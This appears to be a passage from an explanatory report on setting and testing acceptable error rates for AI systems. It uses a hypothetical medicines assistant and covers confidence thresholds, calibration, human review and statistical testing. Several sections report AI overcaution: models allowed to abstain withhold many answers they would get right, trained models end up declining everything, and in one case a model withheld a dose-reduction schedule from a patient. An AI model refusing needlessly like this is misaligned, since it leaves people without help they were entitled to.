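RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model of how delaying self-driving cars would affect deaths on American roads. In one scenario, the cars went on sale in 2020, when they were 10% safer than the average driver, and were about 90% safer by 2035. They saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, and the cars saved 580,000 lives. The researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every one.

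These results assume that cars improve faster when they drive more miles. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and said the right time to deploy the cars was probably when their safety was somewhere between slightly better than the average driver's and nearly perfect. Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, though RAND states that neither influenced the research.

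The argument applies to language models only in part, because a model doesn't automatically improve when more people use it. But delaying a release can still deprive users of benefits. With severe errors in 0.2% of answers and minor errors in 2%, the medicines assistant produces a net benefit of 5,000 units a day if its users would otherwise get no answer. Waiting a year to halve the severe error rate would forgo about 1.8 million units, when the developer could release the first version immediately and replace it a year later. If all the users would otherwise have rung an average pharmacist, however, the first version would do a net harm of 2,000 units a day, and the developer should wait.

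The case for accepting more errors is strongest where people have little other help. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that AI need not always have a lower error rate than people if it supports understaffed departments. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* similarly argues in its introduction that even modest accuracy can ease workloads and widen access to care. WHO accepted less sensitive tuberculosis tests for the same reason.

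Public defenders face the same choice with video evidence. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) explains that one dashboard-camera recording has become as many as twelve streams of footage, which they don't have enough staff to review. An AI that misses decisive evidence could harm a client's case, but requiring a person to watch all the footage would remove the reason for using the AI. An imperfect search could still help if nobody would otherwise watch the footage, provided the lawyers don't assume that the footage contains no useful evidence because the search found none.

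The medicines assistant usually can't tell which patients would otherwise have rung a pharmacist. The Department for Transport's draft principles include avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Giving similar protection to patients who already have access to a pharmacist would mean keeping the assistant's severe error rate no higher than the pharmacist's, which is 0.1% in this example, or 10 severe errors a day. A service that ran only when pharmacies were closed could justify a higher limit, though not the full 0.45%, because some patients could safely wait until morning.

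## Choosing when the model answers, declines or refers to a person

If a system makes more errors than its limit allows, the developer can look for a better model or have the current one answer fewer questions. Answering fewer questions can always bring errors within the limit, because a system that declines every question makes no errors. But the system would have answered some of the declined questions correctly, so reducing errors this way usually also means fewer correct answers.

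### Why errors remain

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace errors to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that the model would make errors even if that text contained none. Their proof compares writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of recognising them.

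Any pretrained model can double as a classifier of statements. If there are N plausible false statements, the classifier accepts a statement as true when the model's probability of producing it is above 1/N. Suppose someone tests this classifier on a mixture, half of it true statements and half false ones picked at random. Apart from small correction terms, the result is:

share of the model's statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the test that the classifier gets wrong

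The factor of two comes from the test's mix of true and false statements. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2N) of the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model produces it with probability above 1/N. When the classifier wrongly rejects true statements, the model gives them too little probability, and most of the missing probability goes to false statements. A model whose classifier gets 5% of the test wrong will therefore produce falsehoods at least about 10% of the time.

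Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. A model's error rate on such facts after pretraining should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that occurred once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed. This problem should hardly affect the usual dose of a common painkiller, which appears in thousands of texts, but an interaction between two rarely prescribed drugs may appear once or never.

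Kalai and colleagues argue that a finished system need not make such errors. A program that answered only from a database of known answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never be wrong, but it would answer very few questions.

The second stage of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher than admitting ignorance, earning 0.1 points on average. Search tools reduce errors, but these tests still reward guessing when a search finds no clear answer.

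### A confidence threshold for each answer

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

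p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only then.

The rule applies the break-even formula to one answer, with the penalty in place of h/b, the ratio of the harm from an error to the benefit of a correct answer. The threshold is therefore h ÷ (b + h). In the medicines assistant, the harm from a minor error is 4 times the benefit of a correct answer, and the harm from a severe error is 199 times that benefit, so the threshold is 80% where an error would be minor and 99.5% where it would be severe.

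Many questions carry a risk of both severe and minor errors. The assistant should then answer if 200 times the probability of a severe error plus 5 times the probability of a minor one is below 1. With a 0.3% chance of a severe error and a 5% chance of a minor one, the total is 0.85, so the assistant should answer. If the chance of a minor error is 10% instead, the total is 1.1, so it should decline.

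Kalai and colleagues considered basing the penalty on real-world harm but judged this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is a serious difficulty for a public benchmark, but less so for a developer who has already described one use and estimated its harms.

Chow derived the same rule in 1970 for programs that recognise patterns. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and declining as a loss of c, the program should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, for which the threshold is 80%. The program doesn't need an exact probability, because it should answer at both 88% and 96%.

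The medicines assistant's threshold for minor errors is also 80%, because its costs have the same ratio. Declining forgoes a benefit of 1, and a minor error leaves the patient 5 worse off than a correct answer would, so c is 1/5. For severe errors, c is 1/200. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a more general version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining can vary from one input to the next, which allows a different threshold for each kind of question.

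### The curve of error rate against coverage

A developer may instead start from the coverage a service needs and find the lowest error rate possible at that coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) formalizes this problem. The best solution is again a threshold on the risk of error, set so that the system answers just enough of the lowest-risk questions to reach the required coverage.

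Suppose the medicines assistant receives 10,000 questions on which any error would be minor, and it can accurately estimate the probability that each answer is right. Each row of the table includes the questions from the rows above and adds a group that the assistant is less likely to answer correctly.

| Probability of being right | Questions | Coverage so far | Error rate among all answers so far | Net benefit from this group |
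|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6,000 | 60% | 1.0% | +5,700 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 80% | 2.0% | +1,500 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 90% | 3.4% | +250 |
| 70% | 600 | 96% | 5.1% | −300 |
| 40% | 400 | 100% | 7.3% | −800 |

If the assistant answers every question, its error rate is 7.3%, far below the break-even limit of 20% for minor errors, so it would pass a test based on that average. But 42% of its answers to the last 1,000 questions are wrong, and answering those questions reduces the total benefit by 1,100 units. The total benefit is highest when the assistant stops at 90% coverage, the coverage set by the 80% threshold.

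A limit on the average error rate can also be too strict. A developer who insisted on 2% would stop at 80% coverage and lose the 250 units from the third group. If every error were severe, the assistant should answer none of these questions, because even its most certain group falls short of the required 99.5% accuracy.

### Whether a model's confidence is reliable

All this assumes accurate estimates of how likely each answer is to be right. Chow made the same assumption, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when these estimates are far off. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

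High thresholds leave little room for miscalibration. If the medicines assistant's confidence in its answers about doses is 99.5% but only 98% are right, severe errors are four times as common as the threshold allows. The average harm per answer is then three times the benefit of a correct answer.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked recent models to read values from images of charts and tables and to state their confidence. Each model answered 102 questions:

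| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same average stated confidence, but Gemini was wrong more than five times as often. Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its stated confidence was much lower, so a 95% confidence threshold would probably make it decline many questions it would get right.

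A developer can correct a consistent bias in a model's stated confidence by marking a sample of answers and replacing each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. The corrected figures help the developer choose which answers to withhold only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Sánchez also had models search folders of financial documents for answers, and reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Recalibration would then make their average confidence match their accuracy, but it couldn't identify which answers to withhold.

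*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested models' stated confidence on multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. Lower scores are better, and they ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was underconfident, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two models beat the one human tester. Scores were generally better for larger models and with longer reasoning, but newer models did not always improve on older ones, so a developer needs to recheck calibration after each change of model.

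### Instructions, training and external thresholds

The easiest way to apply a threshold is to tell the model what it is. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* on 12 versions of small open models, using questions from two trivia collections. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share declined by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have made the models decline more often.

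The models were evidently responding to the option not to answer and ignoring the threshold. In another test, Moon told them how likely an answer was to be right and asked only whether to give it. The models scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that declined everything. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, declined mainly when its internal confidence was low. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor, such as question difficulty. A model can use its confidence to decide when to decline and still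 apply the wrong threshold.

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked the model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and compared that probability with the threshold in software. Raising the threshold could then never increase coverage. When Moon calibrated the conversion on the test questions, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%. When Moon calibrated it on one trivia collection and applied it to the other, it did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75%. A developer should therefore calibrate on questions from the system's users, and recalibrate if those users change.

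Training models to follow a threshold has had mixed results. Moon trained one model with four different thresholds, and it answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions still departed too far from the rule to pass a test fixed in advance. In earlier studies that Moon reviews, a single model trained to handle many penalties responded weakly to them. Models trained for one penalty each did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. The medicines assistant has only two thresholds, so training a separate model for each might be practical.

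Conformal methods rely less on the confidence score being right. The developer marks the answers to a sample of questions and finds the lowest cut-off at which the sample contains few enough errors. One common version adds an imaginary error to the count as an allowance for chance:

(wrong answers given + 1) ÷ (questions in the sample + 1) ≤ target

For a target error rate of 0.5%, the sample must contain at least 199 questions even if the system gets none of them wrong. With 1,000 questions, the system can give at most four wrong answers.

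This version controls wrong answers as a share of all questions, so if the model answers half of them, a target of 0.5% allows 1% of the answers patients receive to be wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average, and only for future questions with the same mix as the sample. It doesn't protect a small group, such as parents asking about doses for premature babies, unless the developer collects a separate sample for them.

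### Human review as a second test

The developer can also send answers to a person before they reach the user. This works like a second diagnostic test after the first, and the errors that remain are the ones both miss:

residual error rate = model's error rate × share of its errors that the reviewer misses

If 2% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer misses 30% of those errors, 0.6% of the final answers are wrong. (Reviewers may also introduce errors of their own.)

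The closest evidence for a medicines assistant comes from doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed the errors in all four. Nine in ten considered the drafts trustworthy.

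Reviewers who catch only a third of errors barely raise the acceptable error rate. In the earlier table of checks, catching 90% of errors raised the limit from 1.0% to 8.3%. Catching a third at the same cost raises it only to 1.3%.

Results in real clinics were slightly better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics had asked GPT-4o for advice. A panel of physicians judged 115 of the responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. Clinicians disregarded the harmful advice in 48 of these cases, but in the other 67 it appeared at least partly in the final notes, a residual rate of about 4.6% of all consultations. The panel found no patients harmed as a result, and in 118 consultations the model's advice removed a risk present in the clinician's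 first notes.

Training doctors to use AI doesn't prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably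 larger.

Experience helps reviewers resist a system's wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

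Citations can make a model's errors harder to catch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors, who answered questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 92% of cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 35% if one did. These percentages are based on 25 and 23 decisions, respectively. The doctors also judged whether the citations supported the model, so a persuasive answer may have influenced both that judgement and their final answer.

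Some kinds of human checking work much better. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, human checking reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors in such notes are common and often produce obvious nonsense, which may be why reviewers catch so many.

The next table applies these results to a version of the medicines assistant whose 10,000 daily drafts include 20 with a severe error.

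| Reviewers | Share of errors stopped | Severe errors left per day |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors checking replies to patients | 33% | 13 |
| Kenyan clinicians considering advice on their own patients | 42% | 12 |
| Dermatology doctors who had first answered correctly | 65% | 7 |
| Reviewers of speech-recognition notes | 88% | 2 or 3 |

Pharmacists might catch a smaller share of errors than the table implies. In the experiments with planted errors, between a fifth and a half of the outputs were wrong. A pharmacist who reads 480 drafts a day would see about one severe error, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. If the model has already declined the questions it was unsure about, the errors that reach the pharmacist may also be the most plausible.

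Adding a person does not always give better results than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials in which doctors who used a model did not reliably outperform the model by itself. Several reviewers in a row can also miss the same error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of invented case citations that got past both a lawyer and a trial court.

### Making review more effective

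One way to reduce over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this helps, and that explanations help when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up 35% of their correct answers when the model wrongly disagreed. Deciding first also loses most of the time the model would save, since the pharmacist has to work out every answer.

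A second model is cheaper than a pharmacist but is poor at detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave automated graders pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Eight designs of grader scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. This matters because omissions made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study of medical advice.

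The grader detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The best version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. People do not seem to find omissions harder to catch than other errors, though they still miss many. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, and another in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

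Combining reviewers helps if they miss different things. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate as a developer adds reviewers.

Review also has to save more time than it takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a financial brief that takes 27 minutes to check, where a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every figure saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). An AI reviewer that knew the error rate checked more as the rate rose, but its pattern of checking did not minimise the time lost. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may take longer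 to edit a draft reply to a patient than to write one from scratch.

### The cost of declining too often

The thresholds of 80% and 99.5% assume that a declined question leaves the patient no better or worse off than without the system. If what happens after a decline is worth r, the threshold becomes (h + r) ÷ (b + h):

| What happens after a decline | r | Threshold, minor errors | Threshold, severe errors |
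|---|---|---|---|
| The patient gives up and skips a useful medicine | −1 | 60% | 99.0% |
| The patient is as well off as without the system | 0 | 80% | 99.5% |
| A pharmacist replies at once | 0.7 | 94% | 99.85% |

The 0.7 is the value of an average pharmacist's answer from the previous section, and it doesn't account for the pharmacist's time. Subtracting 0.5 for that time would lower r to 0.2 and the thresholds to 84% and 99.6%. The model should therefore refer more questions when a pharmacist is readily available and fewer when the queue is long. At five minutes each, 1,000 referred questions a day would take 83 hours, or about ten eight-hour shifts.

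Developers can easily make a model too cautious. The small models in Moon's study could answer 35% to 61% of the questions correctly when they had to answer. When allowed to abstain, they declined 91% of the questions on average, so they must have withheld correct answers to at least a quarter of all the questions. Moon also cites research in which models that learned by trial and error, with the option to abstain, ended up declining everything. According to Moon's summary of *I-CALM* (2026), models respond much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. A developer who sets that reward too high may therefore make a model answer far fewer questions without making it better at recognising its own mistakes.

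A refusal can be dangerous, as in Gringras's alprazolam case, where the model withheld a dose-reduction schedule from the patient. Counting wrong answers would not capture this harm, so the developer should track how often the model refuses and what patients do afterward.

The assistant can also choose something between a full answer and a refusal, such as leaving out a doubtful detail or asking a question, which Kalai and colleagues mention. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child, the assistant might be only 97% sure of the right dose, which is too low when an error would cause severe harm. Asking for the child's weight and the strength of the syrup could raise that above 99.5%, and the parent would get an answer without waiting for a pharmacist.

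## Testing whether a system meets its limit, before and after release

A developer has to test the whole system as patients will use it, including any human review, not just the model. Suppose the limits for the medicines assistant are severe errors in 0.2% of answers and minor errors in 5%. With the weights used earlier, a system at both limits would still do more good than harm.

### Setting the rules before the test

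Before anyone sees a result, the developer should write down the limits, the definition of each error and the number of answers to test. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) requires this for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and forbids relaxing a threshold after the test reveals errors.

The test questions should be a random sample of what the intended users ask, for example from a pharmacy's helpline or a supervised pilot. Questions that staff invent tend to be clearer and more complete than those patients type. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a formal version of this sampling for AI systems in general, in which testers estimate how often each condition of use will occur and draw test cases in those proportions. Existing test sets often don't match those proportions. The developer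 can reweight the cases, but an error rate estimated from only five questions about premature babies will still be imprecise.

Two pharmacists then mark each answer against the reference standard, and a third settles disagreements. The system passes only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its error rate is below the limit. If the test were repeated many times, this bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time, so a system whose true rate equals the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

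Developers should choose settings such as the confidence threshold using different data from the data they test on. In a clinical example, *READY or Not* (2026) chose the threshold on one set of cases, with a five-point safety margin, then froze it and tested the system on 375 others. The confidence bound covers only the cases that the system handled itself. For cases it sent to a person, the calculation assumes a success rate. Since reviewers often miss errors, developers should measure that rate too.

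### How many answers to test

If a test of n answers finds no errors, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report a series of operations without a complication. It follows from the chance of getting n correct answers in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p. The bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

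upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Showing that severe errors occur in fewer than 0.2% of answers therefore takes about 1,500 answers without a severe error. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) gives the same number for software that checks people's ages, where a regulator wants 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of minors will get through. The lowest age cut-off that passed the test by stopping all 1,500 minors also failed to clear 23% of adults. The medicines assistant could likewise pass more easily by declining more questions.

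Much lower rates are impractical to demonstrate this way. One company advertised a rate of 1 in 100,000 for its clinical software before the Texas attorney general challenged its accuracy claims. Demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 answers with no severe error. That is a month of the medicines assistant's traffic and, at a minute per answer, 5,000 hours of marking.

After 1,500 answers with no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.2%, but the true error rate could be zero, so the bound shouldn't be read as an estimate. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make such effects look more common than they are.

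The bound also depends on how many errors the markers catch. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report none. If the pharmacists who mark the answers notice only 80% of severe errors, finding none in 1,500 answers gives a bound of 0.25%, and the developer needs 1,875 such answers to lower it to 0.2%.

### When the test finds errors

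A test that allows no errors will reject most good systems. An assistant with severe errors in 0.1% of its answers, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 answers without one. Allowing some errors makes the test fairer but also longer:

| Errors found | Answers needed for a 1% limit | For a 0.2% limit | For a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1,500 | 300,000 |
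| 1 | 470 | 2,370 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 3,150 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 5,260 | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 8,480 | 1,700,000 |

*Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, which uses a slightly different method, gives 297, 472 and 626 for the first three entries under the 1% limit.

To give an assistant with a true severe error rate of 0.1% a 90% chance of passing, the developer needs to test about 12,750 answers and can allow up to 17 severe errors. As with the rules for sore throats, the required sample grows quickly as the system's true error rate approaches the limit.

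The developer has to choose a row before testing. If the developer plans for 1,500 answers but continues to 2,370 when one contains a severe error, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. Starting again after every error is much worse, because a system at the limit would produce 1,500 clean answers in a row after about 9,600 answers on average, which is less than a day's traffic. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns that anyone who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a sequential method, which accounts for repeated looks at the data.

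Retesting revised versions has a similar problem. If a developer tests 20 versions, all exactly at the limit, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same questions doesn't help, because the developer can end up fixing the system's answers to those questions and little else.

Many results will be neither a clear pass nor a clear failure. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, therefore has a third verdict, "inconclusive". If an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 trials (90%), the confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so its true success rate could be above or below a required 85%. A medicines assistant that isn't yet in use should not be released if its result is inconclusive.

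A random sample provides very little evidence about the rarest errors. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a system that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so half as often. After 520 prompts with no harmful output, the odds that a tester has the worse system fall by only 23%. A targeted search can be far more informative. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a search would succeed against the riskier system 90% of the time and against the safer one 10% of the time. A single failed search would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful output.

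The developer of the medicines assistant could search for rare errors by asking it about every pair of drugs known to interact dangerously. This search would reveal faults to correct, but its error rate wouldn't be the rate that patients experience, because patients ask a different mix of questions.

### Correcting for an automated grader's mistakes

Two pharmacists marking 12,750 answers at a minute each would need 425 hours between them. An automated grader is much cheaper but makes mistakes, so the developer should treat it as a diagnostic test in which a wrong answer is the condition to detect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the usual relation between the true rate and the apparent one:

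apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating the prevalence of a disease:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 6% of the assistant's answers for minor errors, the corrected rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.77, or about 3.9%. This is below the 5% limit, although the raw rate is above it.

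The correction estimates how many answers are wrong, but not which ones. If 1% of 10,000 answers were wrong, the same grader would flag 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 297 of the 9,900 right ones, so about four in five flags would be false.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language-model graders and adds a confidence interval. The paper defines sensitivity by right answers, so the two terms swap meanings. The interval accounts for uncertainty in both the test and the calibration set, which is the set of answers marked by both people and the grader. In the paper's simulations, the grader accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. Its raw scores were too high when the true accuracy was below 75% and too low when it was above. Intervals calculated from the raw scores almost never contained the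 true accuracy, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time.

The corrected intervals can be too wide to show that a system meets a strict limit. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbots gave the better reply, the intervals reliably contained the true figure but averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide. In the medicines example, a calibration set of 500 right and 100 wrong answers would give an upper bound of roughly 5.6% for the minor error rate, even with 10,000 answers in the test, so the assistant would not pass. With 2,000 right answers in the calibration set, the bound would fall to about 4.9%, just low enough to pass.

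But if pharmacists have to mark 2,100 answers anyway, the developer could estimate the error rate from those marks alone. If the 2,100 are a random sample with the same 3.9% error rate, the bound is about 4.6%, which is tighter than the one with the grader. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when the grader helps. At a true error rate of 1%, the grader must be about 99% accurate on both right and wrong answers to meet it. None of the seven graders they examined met the condition on the chatbot comparisons, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier task.

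*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one calibration set for several models, which would save labour, can produce badly wrong estimates. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This is called Youden's J, and it is 0 for a useless test, 1 for a perfect one and 0.77 in the example above. In Fiedler's test, Mistral Large graded two smaller models' answers to biology questions, and J was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven.

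When models shared a calibration in Fiedler's study, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In a simulation, when J differed enough between models, the correction moved the comparison further from the truth. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before relying on the correction. J should also be measured separately for omissions, because automated graders detect them much less well than fabrications.

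A grader is even less help in showing that severe errors are rare. If pharmacists check only the flagged answers, the developer has no upper limit on how many severe errors the grader missed. To show that fewer than 0.2% of the unflagged answers contain a severe error, the pharmacists would again have to mark 1,500 of them and find none.

### Ways a test can mislead

All these calculations treat the answers as independent. Lonkar gives the example of invoices that share one supplier's template, which a system will tend to read either all correctly or all incorrectly. Similarly, 1,500 rewordings of 50 questions about medicines are closer to 50 independent trials than to 1,500. The developer should sample from many patients and drugs, and calculate the bound with a method that accounts for clustering.

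Easy questions lower the measured error rate, but repeating them can still expose faults. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time. The best score was 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). A test that asks each question once can't distinguish a question the model always gets right from one it gets right 99% of the time. If a model with 99% accuracy on a question answers it for 100 patients, it has a 63% chance of giving at least one of them a wrong answer.

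Models can also do well on published test questions because the questions and answers were in their training data. The developer of a medicines assistant wants it to have learned the text of package leaflets, but memorised answers to test questions don't show how it will handle a patient's own wording. If the model gets 0.5% of familiar questions wrong and 5% of new ones, a test in which 60% of the questions are familiar gives an error rate of 2.3%. Testing with new, unpublished questions avoids this problem. A much lower error rate on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty suggests memorisation.

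A system can meet its overall limit while serving one group badly. Suppose 500 of the assistant's 10,000 daily answers are in Polish, and 2% of those contain a severe error, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.195%, which meets the limit, although Polish speakers get severe errors 20 times as often as other users. Each group needs its own sample, because a random sample of 1,500 answers would include only about 75 in Polish, and even if none of those contained a severe error, the upper bound on the group's rate would be about 4%.

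Testing several groups also increases the chance that at least one passes by luck. With five groups that are all exactly at the limit, that chance is about 23%. Lonkar suggests dividing the allowed 5% chance of passing by luck between the tests. Each of the five groups then needs a 99% confidence bound, which raises the sample per group for a 0.2% limit from 1,500 error-free answers to 2,300.

Finally, experts may disagree about which answers are wrong, as in the earlier example of a drug taken while breastfeeding. Lonkar separates four causes of disagreement: a marker's mistake, ambiguous evidence, unclear marking rules and inconsistency in the source. Only the first is simple to fix. Where the evidence is ambiguous, Lonkar would record the ambiguity and check whether the system abstained, instead of requiring a single correct answer.

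A few disputed answers can decide whether a system meets its limit. If the pharmacists dispute 15 of 1,500 answers and find no other severe errors, the upper bound on the severe error rate is 0.2% if all 15 count as right and 1.5% if all 15 count as severe errors. The developer should publish both figures.

### Monitoring after release

Clinical laboratories keep checking tests they have already approved. Staff regularly run a control sample with a known value and plot the result on a chart. A common rule is to stop reporting patients' results if one control is more than three standard deviations from its expected value, or if two in a row are more than two standard deviations away in the same direction. Staff then look for the cause before they resume.

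Laboratories also take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends samples whose values the laboratory doesn't know. US rules generally require five samples three times a year, with acceptable results on at least four of the five for most tests. Staff must handle them like patient samples, and a laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to run the test. These checks mainly catch serious faults. A laboratory that gets 10% of its samples wrong will pass a round of five about 92% of the time.

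The medicines assistant can use a control chart for minor errors because they are common. If the grader normally flags 600 of 10,000 answers a day, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 24, so the alarm would go off above 671 flags. That count corresponds to a true error rate of about 4.8% after the Rogan–Gladen correction. Real counts will vary more, since a news story or a flu outbreak can prompt thousands of similar questions. The developer should therefore base the alarm on the variation observed over the first few weeks.

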